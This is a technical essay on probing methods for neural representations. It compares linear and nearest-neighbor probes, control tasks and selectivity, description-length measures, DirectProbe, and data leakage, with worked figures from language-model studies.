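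Suppose the four error rates are 1%, 15%, 24% and 26%. The architecture accounts for 1 point of the test error. Another 14 points are usability error, because even on its own training images the probe can't separate the classes as well as a supervised network can. The finite number of labels adds 9 points, and the self-supervised network's weaker performance on new images adds 2.

Usability was the largest source of error in the best models of 2016 to 2019, and probe generalization was the largest in later models up to 2022. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If a network gave every training image its own dimension, a linear probe could fit any training labels perfectly but would learn nothing about new images. If the network instead gave all images the same vector, the probe would do equally badly on training images and new ones, so the generalization error would be zero but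 the usability error would be very large.

Which model scores best depends on the number of labels. With all of ImageNet's labels, a linear probe scores about 76% on a wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV and 74% on a large transformer trained with MSN. With three labelled photographs per class, it scores about 37% on the SwAV model and 63% on the MSN model. SwAV's features are easier to separate with a flat boundary, but a probe needs many more labels to find that boundary.

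Dubois and colleagues decomposed only linear scores, but the theory of nearest neighbors suggests which parts of the decomposition also apply to neighbor probes. A neighbor probe does not have the linear usability error because it does not need a flat boundary, as the XOR example showed. Like a linear probe, it has more error when labels are few, since its error depends on how close the stored examples are to the query. It also has encoder generalization error, because the network has usually trained on the reference images but not on the test images. The usability formula would be meaningless for a one-neighbor probe, whose error on its own stored images is zero whenever their vectors are all different.

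If this is right, neighbor scores should often favor the models that do well with few labels. One pair of ResNet-50 networks, DINO and MoCo v3, fits the prediction. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, DINO scores 74.2% and MoCo v3 73.7% with all the labels, but with three labels per class DINO scores 35.9% and MoCo v3 40.4%. In tests by Marks and colleagues, the two have almost identical linear scores, but MoCo v3's neighbor score is 2.2 points higher. A single pair is weak evidence, and comparing neighbor scores with few-label linear scores across all 169 models would be a much better test.

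## Could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

Suppose a probe on a language model's hidden layer names the part of speech of words in new sentences with 97% accuracy. The layer may separate nouns from verbs, or it may only separate individual words, such as "table" and "eat", while the probe learns from its training labels that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. In the second case, the probe would do just as well with meaningless labels, as long as each word always had the same one.

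A probe's ability to learn the answer by itself depends partly on its capacity, the variety of labelings it can fit regardless of what the representation encodes. A nearest-neighbor probe can have more capacity than a linear probe, even though it has no trained weights.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

A linear probe on *d* features can fit any two-class labeling of *d* + 1 training examples, by the same algebra that lets it separate scattered clusters. The points must be in general position, meaning here that they don't all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. Each layer of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers per token, so a linear probe on one layer can fit any two-class labeling of 1,024 examples.

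The ability doesn't end abruptly at *d* + 1 points. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, of all two-class labelings of *n* points in general position, a flat boundary can fit the fraction

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

which is exactly one half at *n* = 2(*d* + 1). With 3,584 features that is 7,170 points. The change around this number is sharp, since a linear probe can fit nearly every labeling of 6,800 points but fewer than one in 10,000 labelings of 7,500.

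A one-neighbor probe has no such limit and reproduces any labeling of any number of distinct points.

Statisticians compare such different methods by their effective number of parameters. This is the sum, over all training examples, of how much the prediction at each example would change if its own label changed by one unit. A nearest-neighbor average gives each example's own label a weight of 1/*k*, so the total for *n* stored examples is *n*/*k*. An unpenalized linear fit with squared-error loss has *d* + 1 effective parameters, or *n* if *n* is smaller.

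| Training examples | Linear, 3,584 features | Neighbors, *k* = 1 | Neighbors, *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 3,585 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,585 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

The 20-neighbor probe's capacity grows with the reference set. It is much less flexible than the linear probe with 1,024 examples, but 14 times as flexible with a million. A penalty lowers the linear probe's effective number of parameters. With ridge regression, a principal direction with spread *v<sub>j</sub>* counts as *v<sub>j</sub>*/(*v<sub>j</sub>* + λ) of a parameter, so the two anisotropic directions, with spreads of 1.9 and 0.1, count as 1.45 parameters at λ = 0.1. These counts are exact only for probes that predict averages, but they are a fair guide for classifiers.

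A probe's capacity to memorize does not by itself raise its accuracy on a test set. If every example gets its own random label, a probe may fit the training labels perfectly and still be at chance on new examples, because the training labels carry no information about the new ones. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) includes such a test for a three-class probe on 13 language models. The probe's accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels. This rules out certain errors in the procedure, but any probe would have scored about a third on shuffled labels, however much it could memorize. Memorizing helps only if something in the training set recurs in the test set, as words do in text.

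### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test that relies on words recurring. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which people have marked each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. "Table" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere, and "eat" as a plural noun.

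A word's meaning and grammar don't help predict its control tag, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang argue that a good probe should have both high accuracy and high selectivity.

They tested linear probes and multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers between the features and the prediction. The features came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in. The table shows results, in percent, for ELMo's first contextual layer.

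| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The multilayer probes beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 20 points on the meaningless control tags. Even the linear probe, which many people choose for its simplicity, gets 71.2% of the control tags right. It has about 46,000 weights, and a fairly small number of common words make up much of any text, so it can do well by memorizing those words.

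Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the multilayer probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, and so did training on fewer sentences. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it did not reliably make the probe more selective.

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, which had led others to conclude that the first encodes parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut there. Similarly, a linear probe scored 96.3% on a version of the network with random weights, almost as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

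*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured selectivity on 25 language models and found that linear probes were generally more selective than multilayer ones. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. For the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", it was close to zero, even in early layers where accuracy was 0.8 or more. Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy on base forms mostly to surface correlations. But a word almost entirely determines its base form, so the real task is nearly the same kind of lookup as the control task, and we should expect low selectivity even if the layer encodes base forms perfectly well.

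The test therefore depends on what gets a random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as random labels for inputs, but omits that the labeled items must recur. If they didn't, every probe would score at chance on the control task, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus a constant.

A probe can memorize labels for recurring positions as well as recurring words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from different positions in a model's written-out reasoning, and some positions have higher success rates than others. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success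 rate but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B, measured in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one.

### Nearest neighbors on a control task

No published test of a nearest-neighbor probe on a control task seems to exist, but its result is easy to derive. Let *q* be the share of test tokens whose nearest stored token is the same word. For these tokens, a one-neighbor probe copies the right control tag every time. For the others it is right only if two words happen to have the same random tag, with probability *m*. The control accuracy is

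$$A_{\text{control}} = q + (1-q)\,m$$

If *q* is 80% and the 45 tags are equally likely, this is 0.80 + 0.20/45, or 80.4%. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2%, so a nearest-neighbor probe could easily appear to memorize better than a linear one, even though it has no fitted weights.

For the real task, let *a* be the accuracy when the neighbor is the same word, and *c* the accuracy when it is a different word. Subtracting the control accuracy gives the selectivity:

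$$(1-q)(c-m) - q(1-a)$$

Suppose *a* is 0.97, because some words change their part of speech with context, and *c* is 0.75. With *q* = 0.80, the probe gets 92.6% of the real tags right and has a selectivity of 12 points. In a layer with *q* = 0.99, accuracy rises to 96.8% but selectivity falls to −2 points. The probe's method is the same in both layers, so the difference comes only from how strongly each layer groups occurrences of the same word.

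This tendency is very strong in many layers. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) collected 10,000 passages that each end in a noun and examined the vectors of those nouns in Qwen3-8B. They varied the number of distinct nouns and, for a noun with *M* occurrences, measured what share of its *M* − 1 nearest neighbors were the same noun. The share was close to 1 in early and middle layers. By the last layers, it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the collections with the most distinct nouns.

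In the most varied of these collections, 5,000 nouns occur twice each, so the measure is exactly *q*. A one-neighbor probe on control tags would therefore score close to 100% in the middle of the network and perhaps 20–40% at the end. The figure at the end would probably be higher with an ordinary reference set, because common words occur thousands of times and only one of those occurrences has to be closest to the query.

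How word identity fades also depends on the network's training task. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) used the same kind of neighbor count on three small networks. Forms such as "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in the higher layers of the networks trained to translate or to predict the next word. In the network trained to fill in hidden words, these forms separated again toward the output, where the network must predict the word.

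A linear map can still identify an input word in layers where nearest-neighbor search has become unreliable. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) searched for the closest input vector to each of BERT's hidden vectors to recover the input word. This worked well up to the fourth layer and steadily worse after it. With a linear map fitted before the search, it still recovered 93% of the words in the last layer. A linear probe on late layers may therefore be able to use word identity as a shortcut, which is mostly unavailable to a neighbor probe.

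Increasing *k* reduces memorization of rare words. If a word occurs three times in the reference set and *k* is 20, at least 17 of the votes come from other words and may well decide the result. Common words occur often enough to fill all 20 places, so their control tags remain easy to predict.

A more direct remedy is to divide the data by word, so that no word appears in both the reference set and the test set. Then *q* is zero, control accuracy is *m* for any probe, and the real accuracy is *c*. This measures whether the layer puts new nouns near known nouns, but it can't test how the layer handles words whose part of speech depends on context unless the researcher looks at those words separately.

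### The case for a powerful probe

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. If that were strictly true, control accuracy would be the same whatever features the probe received. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this in *Probing via Prompting*, using GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They compared a linear probe, a multilayer probe, and a method that puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the text and lets the otherwise frozen network predict the tag. This last method trains no classifier on the features.

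| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Control tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy falls in every row when the weights are random, so it depends on the features as well as the probe. The derivation for nearest neighbors implies the same, because *q* is a property of the layer. The two ways of checking a probe give conflicting results for prompting. It is the least selective of the three methods on the trained network, but on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which is correct for 12.6% of the real tags. Li and colleagues take the random-network result as evidence that prompting learns little by itself.

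Pimentel and colleagues go further and reject selectivity as a goal. They object that control tasks remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one control tag. They also point out that the best possible probe for a control task has no learned parameters. It looks up the word in the training set, copies its tag, and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. A one-neighbor probe comes close to this wherever *q* is high. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to do that, since knowing a language involves a lot of memorizing.

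Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns a task from the features and features that encode the task, which fits their advice to use the most accurate probe available. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "-s", such as "Environmental Systems", for plurals, and that the linear probe did so less often. They suspected that the more flexible probe was combining separate cues on its own. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the multilayer probe makes fewer errors overall, so the example is, if anything, a reason to use a still better probe.

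To put a score in context, they change the features instead of the labels. A control function **c** replaces each contextual vector with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word, and the gain is the information lost in the process:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;Z) - I(Y;\mathbf{c}(Z))$$

BERT's gain over the simpler fastText vectors was larger for grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb, than for parts of speech, which depend less on context. For grammatical relations in English, BERT's vectors removed 0.55 bits more uncertainty than fastText's, out of 4.48 bits in total. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the features are equivalent controls.

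The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Measuring how much information a layer contains calls for the strongest probe available, but if the network keeps all inputs distinct, we already know that the layer contains all the information in the input. To find out what is easy to read, one has to restrict the probe, which is the idea behind usable information. Pimentel and colleagues concede that users of simple probes may have this second question in mind. Selectivity is a rather crude way to answer it, because it subtracts how easily a probe can read word identity from how easily it can read grammar, and both can be easy to read from the same layer. The comparison with fixed word vectors seems the more useful control, because it shows directly what context has added.

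### Counting the bits

Accuracy doesn't measure how much work the probe needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that work as the length of a message. Alice has the features and labels of a dataset, Bob has only the features, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which it gives probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message also needs bits to convey it.

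In the version called the online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a type of probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression, at log<sub>2</sub> *C* bits each for *C* classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the labels up to 0.2%. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. If *t<sub>i</sub>* is the number of labels sent after block *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the probe trained on them, the total for *S* blocks is

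$$L = t_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

A probe that finds the rule early needs few bits to encode the labels in all later blocks, so its total code is shorter than that of a probe that needs most of the data to find the rule. The total code length is closely related to the area under a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision.

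They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 of ELMo encodes each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Sending the tags without compression would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the meaningless control tags than on the real ones, but it needs almost twice as many bits to encode them. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the control tags in eight cases, but the control tags took more bits to encode in all ten. Code length also clearly separates layers 1 and 2, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

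The control task requires a long code because its tags are assigned to words at random. If a text has 40,000 distinct words and 45 equally likely tags, the control tags contain 40,000 × 5.5, or about 220,000, bits of information. No features can predict them, so no code can be shorter on average. Real tags can have a shorter code because they follow rules that cover many words.

The difference between trained and random networks is also clearer in code length than in accuracy. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe on ELMo's first contextual layer scored 97.8%. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones, accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For grammatical phrases, such as noun phrases, the code grew from 570 to 1,081 kilobits.

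The online code would suit a nearest-neighbor probe well, because "retraining" only means adding the latest block to the reference set. Voita and Titov used only multilayer probes, and a nearest-neighbor probe would need one adjustment. If none of the *k* neighbors has the correct label, that label's share of the votes is zero and encoding it would take infinitely many bits. Adding a small constant to each class's votes avoids this. On the control task, such a probe would need about 5.5 bits for the first occurrence of each word and far fewer for later ones, so the code length would reflect memorizing that the probe's accuracy doesn't show. The length would still depend on the distance measure and *k*, so it wouldn't be a score for the layer alone.

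### DirectProbe

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, try to avoid the argument over probes by studying the arrangement of the points themselves. They had found that the accuracy of the same multilayer network could vary by almost 8 points between training runs, although their logistic regressions varied by at most 0.66 points. They want to describe all the boundaries that would separate the training labels, rather than pick one classifier.

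The method groups the training examples so that every group has a single label and the convex hulls of groups with different labels do not overlap. A group's convex hull is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around its points.

1. Every example starts as its own cluster.
2. The algorithm finds the two clusters with the same label whose centers are closest.
3. It checks whether the hull of the combined cluster would overlap any cluster with a different label. For each such cluster, it looks for a *w* and *b* with *w* · *h* + *b* ≥ 1 on one side and ≤ −1 on the other. If they exist, a flat boundary separates the two and the hulls do not overlap.
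4. If there is no overlap, it merges the pair. Otherwise it marks the pair as forbidden and tries the next closest.
5. It stops when no merge is possible.

The XOR points form three clusters, even though they have only two labels, because merging one pair of opposite corners prevents merging the other. With concentric rings, the inner ring forms one cluster and the outer ring needs at least three. If the number of clusters equals the number of labels, a linear classifier should be able to fit the training set.

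Zhou and Srikumar tested five language-model representations on part-of-speech tagging with 17 tags. Four gave exactly 17 clusters, but the fifth, RoBERTa-large, gave 1,487. A linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's 16,860 training examples, missing only about five. A few hard-to-separate examples can evidently break up the clusters almost completely. The best classifier on RoBERTa-large was also slightly more accurate than the best one on BERT-base, which had 17 clusters.

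Capacity also matters in another of their tasks, which is to choose among 46 roles for a preposition, with 4,282 training examples. A pair of roles has 186 examples on average, far fewer than BERT-base's 768 features, so a flat boundary could separate almost any pair even if the labels were random. We therefore learn little about BERT from finding 46 clusters. Tagging is a better test because each pair of tags has almost 2,000 examples on average. Running the algorithm on shuffled labels would show how many clusters to expect by chance.

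The distances between clusters are more informative than their number. Zhou and Srikumar computed the gap between each pair of hulls, divided the range of gaps into three equal parts, and counted the errors of the best classifier they had found. For preposition roles, 97% of the errors involved pairs in the lowest third of the range, which contained 54% of all pairs. Across BERT's layers, the smallest gap and the accuracy of the best classifier both rose and then fell. Fine-tuning BERT on a task widened the smallest gap and raised accuracy. For semantic relations between nouns, the gap grew from 0.42 to 4.73 and accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.0%. Fine-tuning may have widened the gap partly by making the vectors longer.

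The clusters also provide a classifier, which gives each test example the label of the nearest hull. It was more accurate than a one-neighbor probe throughout, and the brightness example suggests why. Ten stored dogs with different brightness span a long line. A new dog of medium brightness lies on that line, so its distance to the dogs' line is zero, while its distance to the cats' line is 2. A one-neighbor probe measures distances only to individual stored examples, and its accuracy here is close to chance.

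| Task, with BERT-base | Nearest hull | Best of 21 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Preposition function | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Part of speech | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Semantic relation | 80.3 | 86.4 |
| Grammatical relation | 87.5 | 91.5 |

DirectProbe replaces one linear probe for the whole task with many small ones, so Zhou and Srikumar's description of it as probing without classifiers is true only in a limited sense. Each check for overlap is a search for a flat boundary, and they measure the gaps by fitting linear support vector machines.

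### Near-duplicates and shared sources

Besides repeated words, a dataset can contain duplicate or closely related examples. A photograph can appear twice with different cropping, news sites reprint each other's paragraphs, and several tissue samples can come from one patient. If one such example is in the reference set and its counterpart is in the test set, the probe can answer by matching the two.

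Near-copies of test examples in the reference set help a one-neighbor probe most. Suppose a layer encodes nothing about a two-class label, but 30% of the test examples have a near-copy with the same label in the reference set. The probe gets all of those right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 65%. With *k* = 20 and a plain vote, a copy has much less influence because it gets only one of the 20 votes. Weighting the votes by similarity restores its influence. At a temperature of 0.07, a copy with a similarity of 1 gets about 300 times the weight of a neighbor with a similarity of 0.6.

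For a linear probe, the average influence of a training label on the prediction for the same example is (*d* + 1)/*n*. With 768 features and 100,000 examples, this is less than 1%, so a single copy hardly moves the boundary. But with 3,584 features and 1,024 examples, an unpenalized linear probe reproduces every training label and will usually get near-copies right too. Nearest-neighbor probes are therefore more vulnerable to copies than linear probes mainly when the training set is large compared with the number of features.

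When examples from the same source, such as a patient, a document or an original photograph, appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognizing the source. To measure this effect, the researcher can run a control task that draws one random label for each source and gives it to all of that source's examples. Accuracy above chance then shows how much the probe can gain by recognizing sources. Shuffling the labels of individual examples does not reveal the effect, because examples from the same source get unrelated labels. A grouped split prevents the problem by putting everything from one source in either the training set or the test set.

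Grouping cannot help when the source and the label coincide. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Researchers often compare texts from before the model's training cutoff with texts from after it. The two sets then differ in topic and style, and classifiers with no access to the model can tell many of them apart. In Braun's baseline measurements on Pythia language models, probe accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points from layer to layer on a split by date, so even a sharp rise at one layer is poor evidence of memorization. Correcting for such differences adds uncertainty. Braun's only significant result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after accounting for that uncertainty.

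A useful check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on the frequencies of short letter sequences and compares it with probes on the hidden layers. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, surface patterns are enough to explain the probe's score. The paper also projects the hidden vectors onto 64 random directions before probing. A linear probe can then fit arbitrary labels on no more than 65 examples. A nearest-neighbor probe would keep most of its capacity, because random projections roughly preserve distances and a probe that uses one neighbor can still fit any labels.

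## Which probe works better on language-model activations?

Linear probes have outperformed nearest-neighbor probes in the few direct comparisons on language models. The largest comparison covered 113 tasks, but its measure favors the linear probe, and it may not have rescaled the features.

### 113 tasks at one layer

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders improve probing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer one in which most numbers are zero, in the hope that each remaining number stands for one concept. For a strong baseline, the paper uses five methods to probe the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, multilayer networks, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

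Each task sorts texts into two classes, for example by whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an answer to a science question is correct, or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The features were the 3,584 numbers that layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B produces for the last token of each text. Kantamneni and colleagues chose this layer because the five methods did best there. They trained on up to 1,024 examples and tested on about 1,900 on average. For each method, they tried ten settings and kept the one with the highest AUC on validation data. The setting was *k*, up to 100, for nearest neighbors and the penalty strength for logistic regression.

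AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Ties count as half, so random guessing gives 0.5. Of the five methods, logistic regression most often had the highest AUC, ahead of the multilayer networks and XGBoost, which can fit much more complicated boundaries.

Kantamneni and colleagues do not state how much worse nearest neighbors performed. On many tasks it cannot have mattered which method won, because logistic regression scored 1.000 on "living room" and 0.999 on recognizing spam. The methods had more room to differ on harder tasks, such as judging commonsense claims (0.695) or telling whether a historical figure was a politician (0.750). The released code, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, saves each method's results separately, so a rerun would show the size of the gap.

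AUC favors the linear probe because its score can take any value, while a one-neighbor probe can only give a score of 0 or 1. If a one-neighbor probe is right about 90% of the examples in each class, the positive example scores higher in 81% of positive-negative pairs and ties in 18%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.90. A linear probe that is also right 90% of the time has an AUC of about 0.965 if its scores follow a bell curve of equal width in each class. A vote among 100 neighbors can take 101 values, so this disadvantage mostly disappears at large *k*.

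Scaling may also have affected the neighbor probe's results. The paper lists *k* as the only setting of the neighbor search and describes no rescaling. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, calls the inputs "raw" activations, but this may only mean that they hadn't passed through an autoencoder. If the features weren't rescaled, a few dimensions could have dominated the distances and hurt the neighbor probe, although using only last tokens avoids the extreme values that language models produce at the first token.

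### Reasoning steps in attention weights

Neighbor probes have also performed worse than linear ones on a different kind of input, attention weights. These weights determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it computes the vector for a token. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou and colleagues (2023) used a nearest-neighbor probe to recover reasoning steps from these weights. One of their tasks was to predict which statements in a problem are needed for the answer. They pooled the weights over groups of tokens to keep the number of features manageable.

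Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, ran both kinds of probe on this task, using their own models and problems. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models on problems with shuffled statements and added irrelevant ones, which made the models' answers much more accurate. On arithmetic problems with the statements in random order, the smaller model got 72.0% right, compared with 42.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

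On logic problems, a linear probe identified the useful statements much more reliably in the model trained on shuffled problems than in the other models. The nearest-neighbor probe scored low on every model, and its scores barely differed between models on problems with many irrelevant statements.

Yao and colleagues explain that a neighbor search treats all attention weights as equally important. Information tends to collect at the first tokens of a text, more so as inputs get longer and networks get deeper, which leaves many of the weights with little information about the statement. A linear probe can learn to ignore them. This explanation is plausible, and the weakness is the same as in the brightness example. Rescaling wouldn't necessarily help, because the problem is the number of uninformative weights as well as their size.

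However, the linear probe's higher score doesn't prove that it measures the model's reasoning more faithfully, since a trained probe can also learn shortcuts. The result is also only indirect evidence about hidden layers, because the probes read attention weights rather than layer activations. Attention weights are never negative, and the weights from one token add up to 1, so each statement tends to get less weight in a longer problem.

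### Probes for social bias

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) compared linear probes with two kinds of nonlinear probe on layer activations. They tested whether six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, encode the gender, race, religion or age of a person in a sentence. They averaged the token vectors at the middle layer and standardized the features.

When every sentence named the group, as in "She is a doctor", linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. The task became much harder when only a fraction α of the sentences did so and the rest had neutral wording and random labels. Hai and Li model the activations as two bell-shaped clusters of the same shape, with the neutral sentences halfway between them. If *s* is the distance between the cluster centers in standard deviations, the highest possible AUC is

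$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences name the group, only one does, or neither does. In the models they tested, *s* was at least 8, so nearly every pair with at least one informative sentence can be ranked correctly. With α = 0.3, such pairs make up 51% of the total and the others are coin flips, which gives 0.755. Linear probes fitted on 300 sentences reached 0.67 to 0.73.

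Under these assumptions, the formula limits every classifier, so neither a multilayer network nor a neighbor probe could exceed 0.755. A nonlinear probe could still have come closer to that limit than the linear one. Hai and Li tested in 72 settings whether one did, with α at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Probe | Detections out of 72 | Median AUC compared with linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
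| Linear | 69 | | |
| Multilayer | 53 | −0.015 | 4 |
| Kernel | 46 | −0.068 | 0 |

The kernel probe is a support vector machine that scores a query by a weighted sum over stored examples, and each example's influence decreases with its distance from the query. Of the probes in the experiment, it is the most similar to a neighbor probe, although it fits its weights to the labels.

A detection is an AUC too high to be plausibly due to chance. With 150 sentences in each class, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.033. Hai and Li multiply this by 1.4 because they found, using pure noise, that cross-validation makes the results more variable. A probe therefore needs an AUC of about 0.577 to count as a detection. With α = 0.1, the highest possible AUC is 0.595, so a probe that scores 0.02 below this maximum misses the threshold. A third of the settings had this α, so the detection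 counts make the nonlinear probes, especially the multilayer probe, look worse than the differences in AUC do.

Hai and Li attribute the gap to variance. A flexible probe adapts to chance patterns in its training data, so its boundary can be quite different from one sample of 300 sentences to another. They inferred this from the scores and did not measure it by refitting the probes on fresh samples. If they are right, the gap should shrink with more data. The ability to memorize cannot fully explain the gap, since the linear probe also ranked its training sentences almost perfectly at α = 0.3. The multilayer probe sometimes did better than the linear probe. Its largest gain was 0.035, on BERT, where the linear probes were furthest below the theoretical limit.

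### Does the variance argument apply to neighbors?

Hai and Li did not test nearest neighbors, but their two clusters allow a rough calculation. If there are 768 features, as in BERT-base, with equal variance in every direction, and the cluster centers are 4 standard deviations apart, the best possible linear probe is right 98% of the time.

For a given query, a stored example from the wrong class is on average *s*² = 16 farther away in squared distance than one from the right class. But noise from the other directions makes the squared distances to stored examples vary by about √(6 × 768), or 68, so the nearest example will often belong to the wrong class.

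A simple linear probe can use the difference between the two class averages as its weights. Averaging cancels much of the noise. With *n* training examples, half from each class, and *d* features, its accuracy is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2/2}{\sqrt{(1+1/n)\,(s^2 + 4d/n)}}\right)$$

The table compares it with neighbor probes that take a plain vote. All values are approximate.

| Training examples | One neighbor | 100 neighbors | Linear, from class averages |
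|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | | 57% |
| 10 | 59% | | 66% |
| 300 | 67% | 89% | 94% |
| 1,024 | 69% | 93% | 97% |

The variance argument applies strongly to a one-neighbor probe, which hardly improves between 300 and 1,024 examples. It applies much less to a vote among 100 neighbors, because the vote also averages over many examples.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which can help the neighbor probe. Hai and Li estimate that their sentences vary in only about four to seven independent directions. With six directions of equal variance instead of 768, the squared distances would vary by about 6, so a difference of 16 would usually be enough for a single neighbor to be right.

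A large *k* could even reduce accuracy on their sentences. Each sentence about a woman has an otherwise identical counterpart about a man, so the stored examples come in close pairs with opposite labels. A single nearest neighbor can be the one with the correct label, but a vote among many neighbors tends to include both members of each pair and end close to a tie. The best *k* therefore depends on how the researcher built the dataset.

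### Small clusters, circles and very few labels

A neighbor probe should do better than a linear probe when a class consists of many small, scattered clusters, but in language models the number of clusters has to be very large. With Gemma's 3,584 features, a linear probe can fit any labeling of up to 3,585 clusters in general position, and most labelings of somewhat more. With 10,000 tight clusters and random labels, a linear probe would almost certainly fail, while a one-neighbor probe would need only one stored example per cluster.

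Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives every distinct word an arbitrary tag, is close to this situation. Most labels that interest researchers are less arbitrary. The comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues could not have shown this advantage, because 1,024 training examples can't cover more than 1,024 clusters.

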